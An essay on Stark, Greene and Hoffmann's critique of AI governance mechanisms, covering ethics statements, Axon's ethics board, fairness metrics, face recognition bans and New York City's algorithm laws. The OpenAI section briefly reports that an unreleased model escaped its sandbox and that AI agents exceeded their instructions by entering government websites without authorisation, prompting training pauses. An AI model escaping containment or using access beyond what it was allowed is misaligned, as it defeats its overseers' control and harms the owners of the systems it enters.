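# Stark, Greene and Hoffmann's critique of AI governance mechanisms

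## The 2019 study of ethics statements and the chapter that extended it

Governments, companies and campaign groups have proposed many tools for steering artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML), systems that learn patterns from data. These tools include ethical principles, software that corrects biased outputs, laws, technical standards and human rights rules. In *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems* (2020), Luke Stark, Daniel Greene and Anna Lauren Hoffmann surveyed these tools, which they call governance mechanisms. They argued that each kind has in practice supported the corporate and state power behind AI/ML, and that reformers who rely on them risk "cooptation and failure". Their text is the last of nine chapters in Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle's *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), a collection by historians, sociologists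 and media scholars.

The chapter grew out of a shorter 2019 study, *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark. It examined only one mechanism, the values statement, which is a public document in which an organisation sets out ethical principles for AI. All three study information technology as a social and political matter. At the time, Greene worked at the University of Maryland's College of Information Studies, Hoffmann at the University of Washington's Information School and Stark at Microsoft Research Montreal. Stark's employer belonged to one of the organisations they studied and sponsored another.

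### How the authors read seven statements

In frame analysis, a method from communications research, the analyst reads a text for what its writers select as the problem, what they offer as the solution and what they leave out. Greene and colleagues used it to study what the sociologist Gabriel Abend calls the moral background, the shared assumptions about what ethics is and how it works that underlie particular moral claims. For example, two people can argue over the moral claim that algorithms should not discriminate without noticing that they share the background assumption that discrimination is a defect engineers can measure and repair.

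Abend's history of business ethics also describes a recurring cycle. A scandal breaks, governments investigate, and ethicists build institutions based on the idea that good morals are good business, until the next crisis. Greene and colleagues saw the same cycle in Silicon Valley's repeated misconduct and apologies.

Their sample runs from December 2015, the date of OpenAI's first statement, to May 2018, the date of the Toronto Declaration.

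| Source of the statement | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, with partners from universities and civil rights groups |
| Montreal Declaration | Academics and industry practitioners in Montreal |
| Toronto Declaration | Human rights groups, among them Amnesty International and Access Now |
| OpenAI | At the time a nonprofit research company with corporate and venture capital sponsors |
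| Center for Humane Technology | Former technology insiders critical of attention-seeking design |
| FATML (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning) | Computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists who met yearly |
| Axon's AI ethics board | A police equipment maker, formerly named Taser, which appointed police officials and AI researchers |

Greene, the lead author, annotated the statements and drew the codes from the texts. For example, she tagged a passage on academic credentials "expertise", a code later split into technical and legal kinds. Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged, and the team recoded in response to some of these divergences. The paper doesn't report how often two coders agreed, so a reader cannot tell whether another team would sort the passages the same way. But anyone can check the quotations, since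 the documents are public and mostly short.

The choice of texts is a bigger worry. The authors judged for themselves which texts were "high-profile", and almost all the texts come from North America. They also vary in type, and include a declaration by human rights groups, a police supplier's announcement and several years of a workshop's calls for papers.

### Seven shared assumptions

Greene and colleagues found that drafters everywhere treated the effects of AI as *universal concerns, objectively measured*. The Center for Humane Technology showed a cartoon brain covered in notification icons and described a problem affecting all of society, reasoning that no human brain can cope with addictive design. Although the concerns were presented as everyone's, under *expert oversight* it is engineers, and secondarily lawyers, who decide what counts as a harm and how to fix it. The Partnership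 on AI planned separate activities for "experts" and for "other stakeholders", a group that ranged from individual users to companies whose business AI disrupts.

*Values-driven determinism* is the paradoxical view that AI is coming regardless, yet humans make it and must answer for it. The Partnership said AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market, so the task left for ethics is to manage AI's arrival. *Design as locus of ethical scrutiny* means asking moral questions about products but seldom about the business behind them. The Montreal drafters did raise the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle they drew from it was to develop AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination.

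*Stakeholder-driven legitimacy* is the idea that wide consultation makes a project ethical, whether or not the advice is followed. The mission of Axon's board included releasing reports that "demonstrate a commitment to public transparency", but the board could not veto the company's plans. *Machine translation* extends the conversation to machines, whose workings should be made clear to people. FATML asked developers to plan how they would explain an algorithm's decisions and to consider using a model that people can interpret directly.

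The theme of *better building* follows from several of the others. If the technology is inevitable and business decisions are not open to debate, the only ethical choice left is to build well. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said it would be "naive and counterproductive" to argue that police shouldn't have new technologies. Greene and colleagues found no statement that offered "not building" as a real alternative. The Toronto Declaration came closest, saying companies "should consider not deploying" a system when the risk to rights is too high or impossible to mitigate.

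That finding is slightly overstated. The Partnership's members pledged to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, which Greene and colleagues themselves call a red line. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, although that project would still build it. In June 2018, a month after the sample closed, Google published principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Ethics statements could therefore include refusals, but a company could withdraw them, as Google did when it dropped its list in February 2025.

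The paper's other main charge is co-optation, in which an institution absorbs its critics' language, or the critics themselves, without making the change they wanted. After researchers showed that face recognition often failed on Black people, Microsoft advertised "inclusivity" work to improve its accuracy across skin tones. The technologist and organiser Nabil Hassein had already asked whose interests a system that reliably identified Black people would serve. Microsoft's work addressed the complaint about errors but not the one about surveillance. Greene and colleagues end by worrying that companies may be listening to scholars who are used to being ignored, but turning their criticism into something the scholars would not recognise.

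### What the chapter adds

"In the interim, little has changed," Stark and colleagues wrote of the statements that appeared after their first study. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in mid-2019. Stark and colleagues read these as an argument for "trustworthy AI" in the service of growth, and for easing AI's development rather than regulating or curtailing it. In February 2020 the Vatican issued a call for an AI ethics, asking for systems that are transparent, inclusive, reliable, secure and impartial. These values have little visible connection to Christian ethical traditions. IBM and Microsoft co-signed the call, which suggested to Stark and colleagues that it was as much public relations as a serious attempt to deal with AI's effects.

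These readings each cover a sentence or two, without the coding used in the 2019 study, and a corporate signature is weak evidence of motive. The OECD's member countries also revised its principles in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

Stark and colleagues offer a new explanation for why such principles multiply. AI practitioners differ widely in technique and training, and agreeing on high-minded abstractions helps them present themselves as one profession and signal who belongs to it.

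Most of the chapter, though, covers other mechanisms: technical fixes that rest on narrow definitions of fairness, national strategies, laws, impact assessments, standards, human rights, and a security framing that hands AI to experts. Stark, Greene and Hoffmann argue that states and companies can use one mechanism to undercut another, or stress one in order to delay oversight through another. They introduce this claim without a worked case, so whether it holds depends on particular examples. They also make the comparison with the technology workers' campaign Tech Won't Build It and the Movement for Black Lives that the 2019 paper had only announced. Their verdicts on individual mechanisms are milder than their thesis. They welcome local bans on face recognition as a first step and call impact assessments potentially promising.

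### Axon's ethics board

Greene and colleagues studied documents, so a company's later conduct cannot show that they misread one. It does bear on the chapter's stronger claim that these mechanisms in practice serve the power behind them. Axon is a useful case because its board was in the sample and its history since then has been eventful and well documented.

In April 2018, as the board began work, civil rights advocates urged it to declare some products "categorically unethical to deploy", chiefly live face recognition on body cameras. Their letter appeared on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital rights group. A year later, the board reached a narrower conclusion. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board found face recognition not yet reliable enough for body cameras and was troubled by the technology's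 unequal performance across races and genders. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products. Axon agreed, and *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quotes Smith on the "serious ethical concerns" the technology raised. Although the board had no veto, it had secured a commitment not to build a product, an option Greene and colleagues found in none of the statements they studied. But EFF pointed out that Axon had left itself free to add the feature later.

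The board's next major case was a drone armed with a Taser. After more than a year of study, the members voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot in which police would have used the drone only where it might replace a gun. On June 2, 2022, days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, with live surveillance cameras around them. Nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had bypassed its own commitment to consult them. The public resignations stopped the project for a while, which the vote had not done. Axon paused it the same day, as reported in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser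 drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

The Markup's 2023 article *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* describes what came next. Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council under one of its executive vice presidents to advise on "a limited number of products per year". The council's reports were not on the company's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. In April 2023 Axon was again writing about robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought a drone maker, though it had not shipped a Taser drone.

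Face recognition returned in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, tried Axon cameras that checked faces against watch lists. One list held 6,341 people with police cautions such as "violent or assaultive", and another held 724 people with serious warrants, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed afterwards. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, said that the technology had become much more accurate and oversight frameworks clearer. "The question is not whether public safety will encounter the technology," Smith wrote, but how to make it improve safety with few mistakes. Smith thus treats the technology's arrival as certain, which is determinism, and making it work well as the remaining question, which is better building.

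Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy impact assessment on the day of the announcement. She held that the law makes no exception for pilots. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police answered that they had to submit the assessment but did not have to wait for a reply. On that reading, the trial could finish before the review did. This comes close to the undercutting that Stark and colleagues describe, except that the police relied on their interpretation of a regulation rather than on ethical principles.

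The trial has resolved little. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks in January. McLeod was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The city's police commission had raised no objection and expected a police report before any further step. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada. That October, Axon (2026) announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier ones. The announcement cites the advisory council but does not mention face recognition.

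The events of 2019 contradict the theme of better building, at least as an account of what an ethics board can achieve. The board also told Axon that its real customer was the community, not the police. That raised a question about the business itself, which the theme of design scrutiny would lead us to expect nobody to ask. But the members had refused face recognition because of its measured reliability, and that objection no longer applies once accuracy improves. Smith gave this reason in 2025. The letter writers of 2018 had objected to the surveillance itself, which a more accurate camera does not address. The theme of stakeholder-driven legitimacy fits these events best, since Axon kept consulting outsiders after 2022 but gave them less independence.

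### OpenAI's pauses and its Model Spec

OpenAI was also in the 2019 sample, and in 2026 it twice stopped work on its most advanced models. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers test it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. In September OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. It halted training from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* counted this as the second halt in three months. Meanwhile the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest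 model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

These were decisions not to build, or to wait, and they are hard to reconcile with determinism. If a company can stop training for eleven days, then people choose the pace of the technology. The decisions also count against the chapter's remark that such companies' statements contain little acknowledgement that anyone can limit AI.

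Better building and expert oversight are both still present in this case. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident of additional safeguards, and its own staff judged when that was. It is also hard to say how much any principle influenced the decision, because the incidents were public and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced the delay. A company with no values statement might have done the same.

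In October 2026 OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The guidance covers how a model should behave once OpenAI has decided to build it, but not whether to build it, how fast or for whose profit. This is what Greene and colleagues meant by design as the locus of scrutiny. OpenAI is also exploring ways of teaching its models why the principles matter. That takes machine translation further than anything in the sample, including FATML's call for systems that could explain themselves to people.

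### Are ethics principles useless?

Luke Munn went further than Stark and colleagues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) conceded that high-level principles are hard to turn into design rules, but argued that their main value is their slow influence on the culture of the people who build AI.

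Axon's history suggests that critics can use ethics statements more combatively, against the company that made them. When Barry Friedman, the board's chair, begged Smith not to announce the drone, he could point to operating principles that required consultation. A foundation that held Axon shares later proposed ending the drone programme and faulted the company for not seeking meaningful input from its own ethics board. In 2025 the law professor Gideon Christian used the board's 2019 finding against the Edmonton trial. None of them had to persuade Axon to accept a new standard, because it had already accepted one publicly. Similarly, the chapter praises Tech Won't Build It partly for open letters that exposed the gap between employers' stated values and their actual practice, which workers can do only if their employer has stated its values.

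Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, made a different case in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Ethics washing is a company's use of ethical language to keep regulation away. Ethics bashing is the opposite mistake, in which critics equate ethics with companies' boards and codes and then dismiss the whole subject. Bietti argues that moral philosophy is a mode of inquiry that people need to judge between policies, including self-regulation and law, and that it does not compete with political organising.

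Stark and colleagues mostly escape this charge. They complain that values statements often lack explicit goals of social justice and equitable human flourishing, which is itself an ethical complaint, and the remedies they list include an overhaul of professional ethics. The limits they found support a broader ethics that covers business models and the option of refusal. Even with a broader ethics, a company could ignore ethical concerns, as Axon did in 2022. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good, "but law needs to be a backstop".

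## Technical fixes for unfair algorithms

After companies promise fairness in values statements, engineers try to build it into software by changing data, a model or its output to reduce a measured bias or make the system easier to explain. Stark, Greene and Hoffmann call these changes technical fixes and describe two families of tools, one for fairness and one for transparency and accountability. They judge both "necessary" but say the tools address "only a small fraction" of the problems of governing AI/ML.

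Companies, universities and campaign groups have all produced fairness tools. Some are designed for fair treatment of individuals, while others compare results across groups such as men and women. The work has a precedent in educational and vocational testing, where specialists had long looked for ways to measure whether an exam was fair.

Transparency tools usually show either where a model's training data came from or how the model used those data to reach a decision. Stark and colleagues object that the builders of these tools tend to define accountability narrowly, as usability or a clear interface. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn from a well-designed screen that a short credit history counted against the application, but not who decided that credit history should matter or how to overturn the decision. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), who defend technical work,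 accept this limit in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, noting that transparency concerns how people make rules and leaves open what the rules should be.

### Why fairness has no single formula

Stark and colleagues call the meaning of "fairness" an open question. Their chapter contains no mathematics, but mathematics strengthens their point, because several reasonable definitions of fairness usually cannot all be satisfied at once.

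The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and that the second led to the first. The argument uses three quantities:

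- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless flags as high-risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

ProPublica compared error rates, and Northpointe compared precision. If p is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, then

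FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The identity comes from counting flags. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by 1−p, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Consider two groups of 100 people, with a tool that has the same precision and the same false negative rate in both:

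| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (p) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses (FNR) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Flags that are correct (PPV) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags (FPR) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Someone in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as a similar person in group B. If a court wanted to cut group A's false positive rate to 5% without losing precision, the identity gives a false negative rate of 80%, so the tool would miss 40 of the group's 50 reoffenders instead of 10. A more accurate tool would shrink the gap in false positive rates, but as long as precision and false negative rates stay equal across the groups, the gap would disappear only if the tool produced no false positives.

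In the COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. If judges gave the maximum sentence to everyone above the high-risk threshold and the minimum to everyone else, the average difference in sentence between the groups, among people who would not reoffend, would be the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of sentences. In the example above, if a high-risk classification adds 12 months to a sentence, group A's non-reoffenders serve 1.8 months more on average.

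Choosing which error rate to equalise is a value judgement that the formula cannot settle. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd et al., 2019) compares a criminal court with an employer that screens résumés. For the employer, a false positive means a little extra work at the interview stage, while a false negative can end a candidate's chances. In court, a false positive can keep someone in custody.

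People also have to decide what the tool should predict. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a company that measures "employee quality" by past salary, which builds existing racial and gender pay gaps into the measure. The same problem affects p in the identity. Courts have records of arrests, not of all crimes, so where police arrest one group more readily, a high p for that group partly reflects police behaviour. A tool could satisfy any of the definitions above and still reproduce the disparity in arrests.

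### What the definitions leave out

Computer scientists often treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit, known as abstraction, is a mistake when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole court system or workplace. In their bail example, a developer may guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparities below some limit, but judges don't always follow the score. If they override it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds. The score may also change what judges care about. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a risk score relates to only one, the prevention of crime by locking people up.

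Another difficulty is that programmers value reusable code, so they may apply the same "fair" method to loans, hiring and bail, although people in each setting have different reasons for calling a decision unfair. Legal fairness also depends partly on procedure. It is illegal to fire a worker because of race but legal to fire the same worker for a legitimate reason. The worker loses the job either way, so a measure based only on outcomes would miss the difference. Finally, a team that starts with the technology and works outwards is never prompted to ask whether anyone should build it. Greene and colleagues found the same omission in ethics statements.

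Measurement can still be useful. Selbst and colleagues, who work on fair machine learning themselves, recommend that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge's likely response, in the system they test. This is demanding but feasible for a bail tool in one county, and much harder for a general-purpose model whose developer doesn't know where customers will use it.

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, questions the idea of discrimination that engineers borrowed from American law. Courts have tended to look for a person to blame, while engineers look for bad data or a bad algorithm. Both overlook social conditions that nobody in particular caused. Courts have also tended to consider race and sex separately. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or with white women. Similarly,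 a tool could have equal error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, and still fail Black women. Some researchers now test many combinations of traits. Hoffmann considers this an improvement, but says these researchers still take the categories as given and don't examine how institutions came to rank people by them.

Hoffmann argues that equal error rates can also have unequal consequences, since a wealthier person has more time and money to contest a wrong decision. Engineers could partly address this by giving more weight to errors that do more harm, if someone measured the harm. They would have more trouble with another of Hoffmann's examples, the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls", because the harm was to people's dignity and there was no loan or job to distribute more evenly. Hoffmann does not consider these limits insurmountable,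 but proposes research directions rather than a standard that a regulator could apply.

### The dispute over inclusion in face recognition

In criticising Microsoft, Greene and colleagues quoted Nabil Hassein's question about who gains from accurate recognition of Black people. The question comes from *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), by Hassein, a programmer who opposes police and prisons. The essay goes further, suggesting that Black people demand a ban on police use of the technology instead of better accuracy. It cites research showing that police face recognition databases already covered half of American adults, and argues that the people who control the technology at any large scale will mostly be oppressors. On that view, being hard to recognise is a temporary advantage for Black people. The sociologist Alondra Nelson similarly warned against confusing inclusion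 in surveillance systems with justice.

The obvious reply is that police may use an inaccurate system anyway, and its mistakes will then fall mainly on Black people. A ban would prevent both the mistakes and the surveillance, so the disagreement depends partly on whether a ban is politically achievable. Better accuracy removes one of the arguments for a ban, but if no ban is achievable, refusing to improve the system leaves people exposed to its errors.

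Measurements of bias in face analysis have helped both people who wanted to improve the systems and people who wanted to get rid of them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose research helped prompt Microsoft's inclusivity work, found that commercial face analysis also performed worse on women. IBM announced improvements too. But Abebe and colleagues report that further research and advocacy led governments to question, limit or prohibit face recognition, and several American cities banned its use by police.

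Campaigners who object to a technology because of its errors risk losing their argument if the errors are fixed. Abebe and colleagues cite Kevin Haggerty, who studied opposition to security cameras and noticed that critics kept arguing the cameras didn't work. Haggerty wondered whether the critics would have been thrilled if the cameras had worked. Axon's ethics board took the same risk in 2019.

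### The case for technical work

Abebe and colleagues accept most of the criticism above and reject the idea that technology can solve injustice on its own. They argue that technical work can still help people who want deep social change, by diagnosing problems, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, or by forcing institutions to be specific. For example, programmers building bail tools had to define the "risk" that judges can refer to vaguely. Critics could then see that some tools predicted missed court appointments, which often happen because someone lacks transport, although the law is concerned with flight and violence.

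Technical experts can also show what technology cannot do. When US immigration authorities planned software to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", computing scholars explained that no method could measure this reliably, and the government later abandoned the plan. Chouldechova's identity, a technical result, also supports the chapter's view that technical solutions are limited. It applies to human judges as well as to software, so it counts against any promise to satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once.

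Algorithms can also make discrimination easier to detect. A researcher can test the same résumé in hiring software thousands of times under different names, whereas a hiring manager can't forget an applicant on request and judge the résumé afresh. But these tests require access to the software, and Abebe and colleagues point out that companies often shield their systems from outside testing.

They also warn that a diagnostic measure can turn into a target. American regulators treat it as strong evidence of discrimination when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Some employers now enforce that threshold strictly while overlooking other forms of bias. Diagnosing a problem also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Americans, for example, have known the scale of mass incarceration for years without agreeing to end it.

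### Does bias mitigation work?

Researchers have catalogued far more remedies than they have tested in use. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 documents, of which 23 dealt with fairness measures and 20 with continuous monitoring. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, so it is better evidence of what experts recommend than of what works. It also describes "fairness drift", in which a system's performance for different groups diverges over time, so a model that passes a test at launch may fail it later.

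The simplest technical fix for a biased large language model is to tell it not to discriminate. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions about people with and without information on race and gender. The researchers tried three instructions: don't discriminate, ignore race and gender, and estimate what you would have decided without knowing them. These instructions only partly reduced the biases, and they moved the models' answers further from those the models gave when the information was actually withheld.

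*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested popular models as hiring managers and found two prompt-based remedies ineffective. Most models rated women more qualified and hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. An auditor who looked only at hiring recommendations would have concluded that women had the advantage.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested models on real résumés, with added details about companies such as Meta and General Motors and, in one case, an instruction to be highly selective. Racial bias reached 7.6% even with anti-bias prompts. Editing the models' internal representations of sensitive traits such as race typically brought the bias below 2.5%. This is good evidence that a technical fix can substantially reduce a measured bias, but the edits require access to a model's internals, which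 an employer that rents a closed model doesn't have.

Amsterdam tried technical fixes in a real welfare system. The city's Smart Check model used 15 data points to select benefit applications for an employee to investigate, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Officials followed recommended practice and revised the model when tests revealed bias. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, says some biases, including one against women, remained in a pilot on real applications. The city then scrapped the system.

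The fix failed, but the measurements gave officials a reason to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such tools in practice support state power. Unlike Amsterdam, Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. But Amsterdam's tests measured only how well the model worked. Even a model that passed them would leave open whether a city should use predictions to decide which welfare applicants to investigate.

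## Laws, impact assessments, audits and standards

Amsterdam was free to decide whether to test its welfare model for bias, but a law can require institutions to run such tests. The middle of Stark and colleagues' chapter covers public rules that might do this and the voluntary standards that developed alongside them.

Stark, Greene and Hoffmann expect little from national AI strategies. Canada announced the first funded strategy in March 2017, and by the end of 2018 nine national strategies had funding. Many of them repeat the broad principles in company statements. They view local face recognition bans and impact assessments more favorably, and are least enthusiastic about technical standards, which "implicitly work within the growth plans of industry" by helping companies make consistent and compatible products.

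Stark, Greene and Hoffmann welcome local bans, which fits poorly with the chapter's thesis, because a city that stops its police from using face recognition has slightly reduced a state power. The body of the chapter supports the narrower claim that most rules up to 2020 were voluntary or partial.

The chapter has no section on audits. The closest topics it mentions are outside reviews of impact assessments, a certification scheme for AI products, and a draft standard that would give auditors definitions for checking face data. This gap matters because lawmakers in New York City and Illinois have since made audits compulsory.

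### Face recognition bans and the EU AI Act

Stark and colleagues list three gaps in the local bans on facial recognition. Most do not cover private companies, most do not cover schools, and many do not cover related techniques such as recognising people by their walk or guessing their emotions.

Portland, Oregon, closed the first gap in September 2020, when it barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but retreated in July 2022, when its council let police use the technology to investigate violent crime. California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapse at the start of 2023. San Francisco kept its 2019 ban on use by city agencies, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police there and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

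Virginia's retreat is the most relevant to the chapter's argument. In 2021 the state all but banned local police from using face recognition. A year later it allowed them to use software that had scored at least 98% in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Virginia thus used a technical benchmark to set the terms for ending a ban, which resembles the undercutting that Stark and colleagues describe.

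European law, by contrast, moved towards bans. When the European Commission published its plans for AI regulation in February 2020, critics complained that it wanted to regulate face recognition without banning it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does contain bans, which took effect in February 2025. It prohibits companies from scraping face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and it bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The emotion rule binds public bodies and also private employers, which the American bans had mostly missed. The Act is weaker on the police, who with authorisation may still use live face recognition in public for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

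Most of the Act's other duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit and welfare. Their makers must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

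### New York City's task force

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an institution examines the likely effects of an automated system before using it. The idea comes from environmental law, human rights law and privacy practice. Canada's federal government, for example, has its departments answer a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at the higher levels. Stark and colleagues say that governments have adopted these assessments unevenly, and that political pressure from those who benefit from automated systems is a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. Their main example is New York City.

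In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member who had been unable to answer constituents' questions about automated decisions, introduced an unusually strong bill. It would have required city agencies to publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test them. City officials objected that this was impractical, created security risks and might let people game the systems. A later draft required only a task force and a public list of systems and their purposes. In December the council removed the disclosure requirements too and voted 47 to 0 for a bill that only created the task force.

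*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the critics' history of what followed. The AI Now Institute published this "shadow report", which draws on advocates and researchers who had campaigned for disclosure. One of the institute's founders sat on the task force, and Luke Stark endorsed the report, so the chapter cites it as a partisan source. But its account rests largely on public hearings. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed the members, the chairs told the council that the task force had not agreed on what an automated decision system was and had not reviewed any that the city used. The city did not plan to give the members a list. A week later, AI Now published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

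The official report came out in November 2019. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had collected more than 400 recommendations and acknowledged that it had sometimes chosen general wording over specific proposals to reach consensus. The law called for, among other things, a procedure to determine whether a system affected some groups disproportionately. The task force proposed a central "Organizational Structure" that would develop a method. The mayor then created the position of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer to write guidelines and help agencies (New York City Office of the Mayor, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order to Establish Algorithms Management and Policy*, 2019).

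This partly supports the chapter's political explanation. A list of systems needs no new science, and AI Now's chart showed that outsiders could compile at least a partial one. But the task force did have a real problem with the legal definition, which was so broad that it included tools performing routine clerical functions. Members who wanted to regulate the important systems had to find a way to exclude the trivial ones.

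The city has since begun publishing an annual report on its algorithmic tools, a weaker version of what the council gave up in 2017. The office of the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, concluded in an audit that "NYC does not have an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). A later review criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools.

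### Local Law 144 and the employer's choice

The council then regulated private employers through City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which governs automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer using such a tool has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

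The audit compares groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores people, the auditor instead compares the share of each group scoring above the median. A ratio of 0.8 just meets the regulators' 80% threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The law would not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool.

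The employer also decides whether the law applies, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could rent the same résumé-scoring software. If one counts the score for 50% of its decision, an interview for 30% and references for 20%, it must commission an audit. If the other counts the score for 40% and the interview for 60%, it isn't covered, although the software may be just as biased. An outsider can't see these weights, and hiring managers rarely follow a formula so exactly.

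Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the findings and wrote to the employers, and found two more audits, bringing the totals to 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

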